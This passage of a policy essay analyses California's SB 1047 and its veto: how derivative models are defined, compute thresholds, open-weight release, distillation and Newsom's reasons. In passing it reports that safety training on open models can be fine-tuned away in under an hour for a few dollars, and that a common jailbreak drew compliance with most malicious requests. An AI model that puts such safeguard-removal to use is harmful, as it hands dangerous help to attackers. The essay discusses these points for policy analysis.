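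Legal commentators read the definition as if the cost clause were not there, and none of the four sources cited here flagged the wording as a problem. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) described derivatives as copies of covered models "whether or not they have been modified". An unsigned summary by supporters, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, called them copies or modified versions. The Recorder's *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024), by lawyers at Winston & Strawn, detailed the thresholds but did not mention the clause. Mowshowitz, who read the bill line by line, wrote that the original developer was responsible for any fine-tune costing less than $10 million.

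The literal reading also has a consequence that legislators are unlikely to have wanted. A commercial chatbot is usually a fine-tuned copy of a "base model", and more than 99% of the computing goes into the base model, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024). If the computing for a model cost $150 million, fine-tuning might account for $1.5 million or less. The company's own chatbot would then not have been a derivative, and the shutdown rule might not have applied to it.

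The literal reading has an even stranger result under the bill's exclusion for public information, which applied if an ordinary person could get the information from a source other than a covered model or derivative. If someone spent a few dollars to strip the safeguards from an open covered model and put the result on a website, that copy would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. The developer could then have cited it as an independent public source for whatever information an attacker got from the original model.

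California courts can depart from the literal wording of a law when it leads to absurd results, and a judge could also have relied on other parts of the bill. The bill counted a copy combined with other software as a derivative, whatever it had cost to modify, and almost anyone who runs a model combines it with other software. The developer's testing duty also covered fine-tuning regardless of cost, and the state could still have argued that the original model "materially enabled" the harm. The mistake would have given a developer's lawyers grounds to dispute its duties, mainly those on safeguards and incident reports for modified copies, but it would not have exempted open models.

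### Two hundred thousand tokens

In June, the privacy committee saw a more serious difficulty, which was that fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour with very little data. It cited leaked specifications that put GPT-4's training text at about 13 trillion tokens, a figure it thought roughly right. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one token for every 65 million in the original training text.

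GPT-4 was too small for the bill to cover, but the same proportions can be applied to a larger model, such as one trained on 13 trillion tokens with exactly 10^26 operations. If each token of fine-tuning takes as much computing as a token of training, fine-tuning would reach the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations at about 3.9 trillion tokens. The model's behaviour might begin to change at 200,000 tokens, but the original developer would remain responsible for changes made with up to nearly 20 million times as much text. The committee wrote of the developer's task that "It is not clear that this is possible."

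The change would also be cheap. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model of this size has about 1.3 trillion parameters, and fine-tuning it on 200,000 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^18 operations. At the rate Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, that is 75 minutes of work for one chip and costs about $2.50. The model would not fit on one chip, so many chips would share the work. Brookings reported that, in practice, people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

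Howard used Qwen 2 72B, an open model from China, as an example. Its developers had trained it to follow the government's line, so its answers were that Taiwan had never been a country and that reports of detention camps in Xinjiang were lies. A group outside the company fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time. In the new version's answers, Taiwan was a sovereign state with disputed status, and China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims.

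Opponents of the bill could fairly cite these figures, because a developer can't guarantee how its model will behave if a stranger can undo the safety training for a few dollars. Lowering the legal limit to the point where behaviour changes would not have helped much, because responsibility would then have passed to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model on a hundred examples. Hobbyists, small companies and criminals would all have taken on the duties of a frontier developer, and the original developer would no longer have been responsible for the most predictable misuse of its model.

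The figures are just as useful to the bill's supporters. If an open model's safeguards can be removed in 45 minutes, a company that publishes a dangerous model is in effect giving everyone the model's abilities, and should find out what they are before release. The bill required only reasonable care in doing so, not a guarantee.

A small amount of fine-tuning works well for removing a refusal because the model already has the knowledge, but teaching a model a difficult subject that was missing from its training takes far more text and computing. A developer therefore has some influence over what others can make an open model do, because it can decide what the model learns before release.

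### Bengio on decisions that can't be reversed

Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source, but he didn't think of it as "an end in itself". His main argument was that nobody can undo a release. He cited an open model, which he did not name, that people were using "at a massive scale" to make child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but the model was already public and "we can never go back".

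The example is good evidence that terms of use don't stop criminals and that a release is permanent. It is a weaker argument for SB 1047, which would not have prevented the abuse. Open image generators cost far less than $100 million to train, and the abuse, terrible as it is, does not fit the bill's definition of critical harm. Bengio was using a small model to show what could happen with a more dangerous one.

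The permanence of open release also affects when a company should publish a model's weights. A developer can first offer a new model only through its own servers, spend six months watching how people misuse it, and then publish the weights. If it publishes first and learns of a danger later, it cannot take the weights back. Waiting deprives researchers and start-ups of the weights, but only for those six months.

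Bengio wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable, rather than "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident". His concern makes sense because one company can release a dangerous model even if all the others hold back. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases its model is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

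SB 1047 would have met this request only in part. Elected legislators wrote the standard of "unreasonable risk", but each company would have applied it first, and a court might have reviewed its decision after a disaster. The nine-member board overseeing the bill's rules would have included someone from the open-source community, but the board would have had no power to approve or forbid a release.

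Bengio acknowledged that the bill could affect advanced open models. He wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for models much more capable than those of 2024.

### The case for leaving open models alone

Opponents pointed out how widely open models were used. The AI Alliance counted more than a million downloads of Llama 3 and over 600 modified versions that users had uploaded to the website Hugging Face. It also cited a model for satellite and map data that IBM had built with NASA, and StarCoder, a family of programming models from a community with members in more than 60 countries. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) gave examples from medicine and chemistry, and argued that researchers and regulators can test an open model more easily than one a company keeps to itself.

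Understanding AI reported from a meeting between Wiener and sceptical founders that critics feared start-ups would be hurt most if Meta stopped publishing its weights because of liability. Meta wrote in a June letter that the bill "discourages a key avenue" for small businesses to compete, according to the Washington Examiner. LeCun raised the same concern about start-ups and academic research. Wiener usually replied that the bill did not cover start-ups, but this didn't address the concern, because a law that cuts off a company's supplier can hurt the company without regulating it.

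The supplier might well be sensitive to legal risk. A company that sells access to a model earns money from every user to offset the risk of a lawsuit, while one that gives the model away gains mostly indirectly, such as through a better reputation or free improvements from outside programmers. Even a small chance of having to pay for a catastrophe could lead such a company to keep the weights private, and nobody could force it to publish them.

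The bill's duties would also have applied to a company that used a covered model only in its own products. If Meta had trained a covered Llama model for its own apps, it would have had to write the safety plan, do the testing and pay for the audits whether or not it published the weights. Publishing them would have made the safety assessment harder and exposed Meta to possible liability if it did the assessment badly.

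Start-ups would also have kept access to a large and improving supply of exempt models. The AI Alliance warned in May that the bill seemed intended to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". That fear was reasonable at the time, because the draft also covered smaller models with similar performance, and cheaper models would have met that test as methods improved. The final bill dropped the test and exempted any newly trained model that cost $100 million or less in computing. As computing became cheaper, developers could have released stronger models every year without exceeding that figure.

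Changes to the bill in August removed the grounds for some of the open-source groups' complaints. Mozilla and its co-signers objected on 8 August that developers could not name in advance the tests that would show a derivative was safe, and that the bill defined open-source AI too narrowly. The amendments a week later met the first objection, and the enrolled text did not define open-source AI. The AI Alliance said in a later statement on a possible veto that its concerns from May remained, including "undue burdens" on open-source development.

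### Release and deployment

Jeremy Howard, who helped develop the fine-tuning method behind modern language models, objected to the bill's treatment of open models on technical grounds. He distinguished *release*, which means giving someone else the weights and code, as Meta did with Llama 3, from *deployment*, which means running a system that uses them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

Jeremy Howard argued that a model on its own is a list of numbers and a short program that multiplies them, and that it can't hurt anyone until someone connects it to something. He wanted the law to regulate only deployment. Developers can test how a complete system behaves in practice, monitor its inputs and outputs, and put a person in charge of it. His proposal went further than Andrew Ng's proposal to regulate applications, because it would have included systems that a laboratory runs only internally.

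He then argued that the bill would block open frontier models entirely:

1. Anyone can quickly fine-tune a released model for any purpose.
2. The bill requires developers to show that a model can't cause harm before they release it.
3. No developer can show this about a model that anyone can change, so no developer could release one.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the second was too strong even for the June draft he was reading, which required only "reasonable assurance". It is plainly wrong for the enrolled text, which let a developer release a model that carried some risk. The first premise is also exaggerated, since a few hours of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals but can't teach it everything.

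OpenAI ran a test of the kind that Howard's argument suggests is hopeless. Before releasing the weights of its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company fine-tuned it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported that the altered model was still weaker than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was only slightly better than existing open models. The test did not prove the model safe, because a company can't try every possible modification, but it was close to what SB 1047 would have required.

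A law that regulated only deployment would be as hard to enforce against criminals as Ng's proposal, and Howard acknowledged that regulation "can't actually control what people do". If a released model could help someone cause a catastrophe, its publication is the last point at which regulation can influence a law-abiding company.

Howard was right that the June draft's definitions had a problem. The draft defined an "artificial intelligence model" as something that generates outputs able to influence its surroundings, which he thought excluded a base model that only predicts missing words. In a follow-up article, *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024), he wrote that the privacy committee had since told him the wording was originally meant for whole systems. The enrolled text used that wording to define "artificial intelligence" in general. This change removed the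 basis for his argument that base models were exempt, but the bill did not adopt his remedy, because its duties still applied to release.

He also predicted that open-source work would leave California. Zoe Lofgren gave a similar warning in the letter published by the House Science Committee's Democrats, noting that Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe. That dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training, so it is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a safety law. It does show that Meta was willing to withhold a model from a large market. But leaving California might not have freed developers from the bill. Gibson Dunn observed that nothing in it required a developer to be in the state, or a model to be trained or offered there. A company in Texas would have had to argue in court, perhaps successfully, that California could not regulate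 it.

### Open models without the law

No prominent open model of 2024 came near the bill's limits. Llama 3.1 405B reached 38% of the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which Howard named in June as the largest open model, had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, or 18% of the threshold. The AI Alliance acknowledged in May that no openly available model had reached 10^26. If Newsom had signed the bill, every model that start-ups and universities were then downloading would have stayed legal and free of the bill's duties.

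Meta's next open models, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, would also have been exempt. Meta released them in April 2025, and its published figures imply about 4 × 10^24 operations for Scout and half that for Maverick. It announced a much larger model, Behemoth, at the same time but did not publish it. Going by Meta's description, Behemoth would have used about half of the bill's compute threshold.

By then Meta had also adopted a rule that resembled the bill's. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, the company said that if it judged a model to pose a high risk of helping someone carry out a catastrophic attack, it would not release the model until it had reduced the risk. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence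 laboratory, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

Meta therefore became more cautious about open release without SB 1047. Competition was probably as much a reason as safety, since a company that has spent billions of dollars trying to catch up has an obvious reason not to give the result to its rivals. The change weakens the assumption behind much of the opposition to the bill, that Meta would keep publishing its best models as long as California didn't regulate it. It doesn't prove that the law would have been harmless, because liability could have made Meta more cautious sooner.

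Howard had warned that restrictions in California would make Americans depend on Chinese models. That has largely happened without the restrictions. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed ones. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

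#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's model is also the best recent evidence of what a developer can do before giving up control of a model. The company launched it on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

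Moonshot showed that a developer can make an open model less dangerous without relying on refusals. Someone who downloads the weights can't recover the missing knowledge by persuading the model to cooperate, although they could try to restore it with further training. Moonshot's work, which no California law required, counts against the claim that the developer of a general-purpose model is helpless.

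The effect was small, however. The filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points the score would otherwise have gained over the previous model's, about a sixth. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. The published model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced, and the company can't withdraw it.

It is hard to say whether Moonshot would have satisfied SB 1047. The bill would have applied only if the model had passed both size thresholds and California could enforce its law against a Chinese company. A court would then have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. The filtering would have helped Moonshot's defence, but the 81% score on a hacking test would have weakened it. However, such a test is different from attacking a power grid, and Moonshot could have argued that attackers already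 had other tools nearly as good.

That last argument would have helped any developer not in the lead. A developer would have been liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm, so the first company to publish a model with a dangerous new ability would have carried most of the legal risk. A later company with a similar model could have argued that its release made little difference. With Kimi K3.1 Pro already public, a weaker American open model would probably have added little danger and brought its developer little liability.

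The leading open models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than they are in general. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI (2026), estimated in October that open models take six to seven months to catch up. This gives defenders about half a year to prepare after a closed model shows a new ability, because during that time its owner can watch for misuse and cut off attackers. Two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test around the start of December 2026. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model that can do this by the middle of 2027.

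## Model size as a measure of danger, and Newsom's veto

When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his main technical objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. This argument had played little part in the campaign against the bill. It looked much stronger within four months, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and very capable model. But there are good reasons to doubt that this objection was why he vetoed the bill.

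### What Newsom accepted and rejected

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's supporters on more points than a veto would suggest.

| Newsom's position | Whose case it supports |
| --- | --- |
| California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" | Bengio and Wiener |
| He disagrees with people who see "no problem here to solve" | Bengio and Wiener |
| A California-only law "may well be warranted" | Wiener, against OpenAI and Lofgren, who wanted federal rules |
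| Developers need safety protocols, and "bad actors" should face enforceable penalties | Bengio and Wiener |
| The bill ignored whether anyone uses a system in a high-risk setting | Ng and Meta |
| The bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" | Lofgren, and Meta's complaint about missing benchmarks |
| The bill might hold back useful innovation | LeCun, Ng and Meta |
| Smaller, specialised models may be as dangerous as large ones | Neither campaign |

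SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and let the Attorney General enforce them, so on those points Newsom was describing something close to the bill he vetoed. He also took catastrophic risk seriously. On the day of the veto, he signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency services office to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including ones that could cause mass casualties, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

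Newsom did not mention open source or developers' liability, the two subjects LeCun and Meta had pressed hardest. The closest he came was the phrase "bad actors", which could mean careless developers or criminals who misuse their models. His published reasons are therefore not evidence that he accepted LeCun and Meta's arguments on these subjects, though the arguments may have influenced him, since a short message can leave things out.

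On deployment, he complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. This is a version of Ng's argument that the law should regulate applications, and it misdescribes the bill. A shop that used a covered model to answer questions about refunds would have had no duties under the bill. The developer would have assessed the model before release and could hardly have limited the assessment to refunds, because the same model might also be able to find flaws in a power station's software.

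On the day of the veto, Newsom's office used the nonstandard term "empirical trajectory analysis" for the work of a new expert group, which would study "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". The term presumably means using measurements to forecast how quickly abilities and dangers will grow. It is sensible for a state to want such forecasts, but the focus on frontier models fits awkwardly with Newsom's other objection, because frontier models are the large ones, and he had just criticised the bill for covering only those.

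### Why the bill counted operations

SB 1047's duties began before training, so the legislature needed a way to decide which models to cover before they existed. Nobody can measure what a model can do before it is trained, which is why the abandoned "limited duty exemption" had been unworkable. But a developer can calculate how many operations training would take from the number of chips it has reserved, their speed and how long it plans to run them.

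Computing power is also a fairly good predictor of general ability. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the model's error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. If a developer divides its compute optimally between N and D, the formula implies that ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the error above E.

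Models that predict text better tend to be better at most other things, some of them dangerous. But the formula is only about prediction. A legislator can't use it to work out at what point a model becomes able to help with a biological weapon, or whether a particular company's model will have safeguards.

The third attraction of a high threshold was that it exempted small developers. A university laboratory or a start-up with $10 million can tell without legal advice that it hasn't spent more than $100 million on computing. If the law had instead covered any model with dangerous abilities, every developer would have had to test its models to learn whether the law applied.

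In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds on these grounds, but only as a first filter. They argued that regulators should use training compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and then base the developer's precautions on what that scrutiny finds. SB 1047 mostly followed this pattern. Developers would have had to assess models above a certain size, and the results would have determined whether they could release them. Newsom asked whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks" instead of counting operations, but the bill would have required such an evaluation for every model above its threshold.

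### How small models catch up

The filter works only if dangerous models are large, and there are several ways in which that can stop being true.

Training methods improve, so models need less compute over time to reach the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Cutting the requirement from 10^26 operations to 10^25 takes about 3.3 halvings. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations would match SB 1047's smallest covered model after about 27 months, or 17 to 46 months across the plausible range.

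The Assembly's privacy committee, which supported the bill, had recognized in June that the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations could be too high or too low. It thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm, but found it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be able to. The European Union had already set its own threshold at that level. The committee also thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be "completely harmless", and that in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when others were a thousand times larger.

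Later research also gave that worry some support. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have trained between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A fixed limit can therefore cover dozens of ordinary large models but miss a small one with an unusual and dangerous skill. Kumar and Manning found that a limit defined relative to the largest training run so far would cover a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year.

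#### Thinking for longer

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, two weeks after the legislature passed the bill. It was one of the first widely used "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each problem. It solved 93% when OpenAI had it make 1,000 attempts at each and used a scoring program to choose among them. The training was the same in both cases. The higher score came from using more computing power to run the model, which SB 1047 did not count.

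Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University who opposed the bill, told VentureBeat that its size thresholds were already going out of date and would miss models like o1. Epoch AI found a related problem a year later. It estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier, because the company had concentrated on teaching a smaller model to reason.

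#### DeepSeek

The best evidence for Newsom's argument is R1, an open reasoning model that DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3.3% of SB 1047's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments, and later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

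DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek had matched one of the best American models, at least in mathematics, for about 6% of the bill's cost threshold.

DeepSeek then showed that much smaller models could gain the same ability through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. It trained several small open models from other companies on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that it had generated in building R1. One with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 55.5% on the AIME. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released eight months before R1, scored 9.3% in the same comparison.

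SB 1047's rules on derivatives also would not have applied to a distilled model, because they were limited to copies of a covered model. A small model trained on a large one's answers is a different network with different weights.

However, the small models' performance depended on the large one. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason by trial and error, without R1's examples, the model scored 47.0%. The same model scored 72.6% when trained on the examples. If the most capable small models learn from large ones, a law that makes developers test large models will often lead them to test the model where a dangerous ability originated.

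Mathematics is also not one of SB 1047's critical harms. In September 2025, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute whose guidance Newsom had cited, tested DeepSeek's models and found that they trailed the best American ones, most of all in software engineering and hacking. Money and computing power therefore still affected at least one of the abilities the bill addressed. The center also found that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A developer's safeguards, which a compute threshold does not measure, can matter as much as the size of its model.

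#### Biological models

Newsom wrote of "smaller, specialized models", and specialization matters in biology. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 on DNA rather than ordinary text and released it in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the bill's limit. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants because they saw how people could misuse a model trained on them.

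Later that year, researchers at Arc and Stanford used Evo models to write complete genomes for a virus that attacks bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, and a skilled laboratory had to build and test them. A general chatbot that helps a beginner may well be the greater danger for now. Still, designing a virus is relevant to the first category of critical harm in SB 1047, and no plausible version of the bill's size limits would have covered these models.

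The legislature could have covered models like Evo 2 by also adopting the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order used the same 10^26 figure as SB 1047 for general models, but set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training Evo 2 took about twenty times that many operations.

### Whether the gap justified a veto

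Supporters of the bill replied to Newsom that the state could have changed the compute limit starting in 2027, and that a law's narrow coverage is a reason to pass a broader one.

The agency's power to change the compute limit would have helped less than it appears, because a new model also had to pass a $100 million cost threshold that the agency could not lower. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute limit below that point would have brought in no new models. V3 would have been exempt under any limit the agency could have set. The agency could easily have raised the limit to spare large models that proved harmless, which was half of the privacy committee's worry, but its power did not address Newsom's concern that smaller models could also be dangerous.

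The other reply is much stronger. Michael Cohen, quoted in thezvi's commentary on the veto, wrote that Newsom could have started with rules for bigger models and had the legislature extend them later. Dangerous abilities have also tended to appear first in the most expensive models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal results on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025. DeepSeek reported one that December with a version of V3.2, which took very roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Neither American company published its training compute, but both probably used far more.

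If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a law that covers only the largest models would give the public a few months' warning of what small models will be able to do, but it would not stop anyone from releasing them. Vetoing such a law removes the warning and still leaves the small models unrestricted.

Newsom answered that partial coverage could create "a false sense of security". That could happen if officials or companies relaxed because they thought the law had dealt with the problem. But this would justify a veto only if complacency did more harm than testing the largest models did good, and he offered no evidence that it would. His claim that smaller models "may emerge" as more dangerous is as hard to refute as Bengio's "real possibility" of catastrophe within years.

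Some of his critics were too dismissive. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relaying the supporters' side of the story, doubted that "a single person in the world" held Newsom's view about small models, but thezvi quoted a researcher, Ashwinee Panda, who called it "remarkably prescient" because people outside the leading laboratories would soon copy their distillation methods. R1 appeared less than four months later.

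### What Newsom said before the veto

While he was still deciding on the bill, Newsom publicly raised different concerns. On 17 September he told a conference held by the software company Salesforce that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He added that signing the wrong bills over several years could profoundly damage the state's competitiveness, and that some of the other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical". He also said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

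He also seemed undecided. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that he had listened backstage at the conference to two leaders in the field argue about the bill, and had gone "back and forth". He said the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". He also told the audience he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

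Traders on the prediction market Polymarket responded to the speech by lowering the odds of Wiener's bill becoming law from 46% to 20% that day, according to thezvi.

Neither newspaper reported Newsom raising the danger of small models. His remarks are probably a better guide to his thinking than the veto message, because he made them before he had a decision to defend. But he was speaking as a politician to an audience of technology companies, which may have influenced what he said.

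Newsom's later conduct also suggests that he did not veto SB 1047 mainly because it ignored small models. In 2025, eight months after R1, he signed SB 53, which likewise applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He said of the balance between safety and innovation, "This legislation strikes that balance" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

Wiener gave another reason for doubt when he told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his while the bill went through the legislature. An amendment to cover biological models would have taken only a paragraph. But governors often stay out of negotiations over bills that might never reach them, so the lack of engagement is weaker evidence than SB 53.

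#### Was the worry about innovation reasonable?

Newsom had more at stake than most governors. He wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and the state budget depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry.

thezvi looked for signs of the feared damage in share prices. If investors had expected SB 1047 to slow AI down, shares in companies such as Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, should have fallen when the bill seemed likely to pass and risen after the veto. He saw no substantial movement on 17 September or on 30 September, the first trading day after the veto. This test can rule out only a large effect. Investors may already have expected a veto, and the bill could have harmed start-ups or university research without changing the price of Nvidia.

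### Pressure from Congress and the industry

Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Newsom on 15 August to ask for a veto. Zoe Lofgren led the group, which also included Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They argued that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They also repeated Lofgren's complaint about "hypothetical existential risks" and said the bill ignored "demonstrable" ones such as deepfakes.

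Newsom's language resembles theirs. He drew the same contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical risks at the Salesforce conference, and in his veto message he praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety". Four days after the group's letter, Lofgren and Eshoo sent the Assembly's speaker another, copied to Newsom, saying there was no "evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. Newsom's demand for an empirical analysis resembles that objection. After the veto, Lofgren praised him in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

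The similar wording is only modest evidence that the two members influenced Newsom, because the phrases are common and his staff could have found them in many places. Newsom also rejected one of their main arguments, that California should leave the subject to Congress. Still, his veto message reflects their arguments more clearly than those of any other opponent.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and an ally of Newsom, called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" in an interview reported in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Some people suspected her of trying to weaken Wiener, who might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. She denied this, saying her position had nothing to do with elections. When Newsom vetoed the bill, she thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" rather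 than big technology companies. His published reason was almost the opposite, since he had faulted the bill for leaving out the smaller models that such people build.

The industry lobbied him as well. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist. According to the Los Angeles Times, Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying California's government on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. One was Ron Conway, whom Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources put first among the people the governor might have wanted to please.

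These facts show that the bill's opponents could reach Newsom easily, but not that he vetoed it as a favour. In the same year he signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children, which a trade group representing Meta and Google had opposed. SB 1047 also had famous supporters, including more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers who urged him to sign it. The public seems to have favoured the bill. In a poll whose wording Ball helped to write, 62% of respondents supported it and 25% opposed it, though few voters were likely to choose a governor over the issue.

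Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a less sinister explanation. He said that few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the AI industry, and that a veto may have seemed safer with so many in the industry calling the bill dangerous. This fits Newsom's account of listening to two experts and agreeing with each in turn. If Kousser is right, the disagreement among scientists may have mattered more than anything a particular scientist said, because Newsom's doubt alone helped LeCun and his allies, and Bengio had to overcome it to get the bill signed.

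### Reactions

LeCun called the veto "sensible", VentureBeat reported. "We won!" Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024), where he thanked LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Marc Andreessen and others for defeating the bill. He quoted Newsom's phrase about empirical trajectory analysis with approval but left out the argument about small models. That argument worked against his aims, because a law that followed it would apply to the start-ups and open-source developers he wanted to protect.

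Ball supported the veto but warned that rules based on how people use AI could become far more burdensome than SB 1047. As an example, he cited an existing requirement that would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI, which followed from one of Newsom's own executive orders.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, since leading AI scientists had helped to write it. Their involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously, but it isn't the measurement of risk that Newsom had asked for. Wiener's stronger arguments were that the companies' safety promises were now unenforceable and that no binding American rules had taken the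 bill's place.

His statement cited Bengio's August article in Fortune as evidence of scientific support. Bengio answered the demand for better evidence most fully in January 2025, in the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chaired for 30 countries. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when a danger arrives, because AI can improve so quickly. Newsom had acknowledged both risks in his veto message, but he did not say how much evidence he would have needed to sign the bill.

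## What SB 53 kept, dropped and added

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations and the idea that developers should write down how they will prevent a catastrophe. It dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the yearly audits, the shutdown requirement and most of the liability. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, had a group of experts study the subject, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

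### The expert group

Newsom chose three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticized SB 1047 in Fortune; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The California Governor's Office (2025) described their task as a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, which addressed the complaint in his veto message. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments, and released the final version on 17 June.

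*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It also made no forecast of its own, so it did not give Newsom a projection of when models would become dangerous. It reported that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each view.

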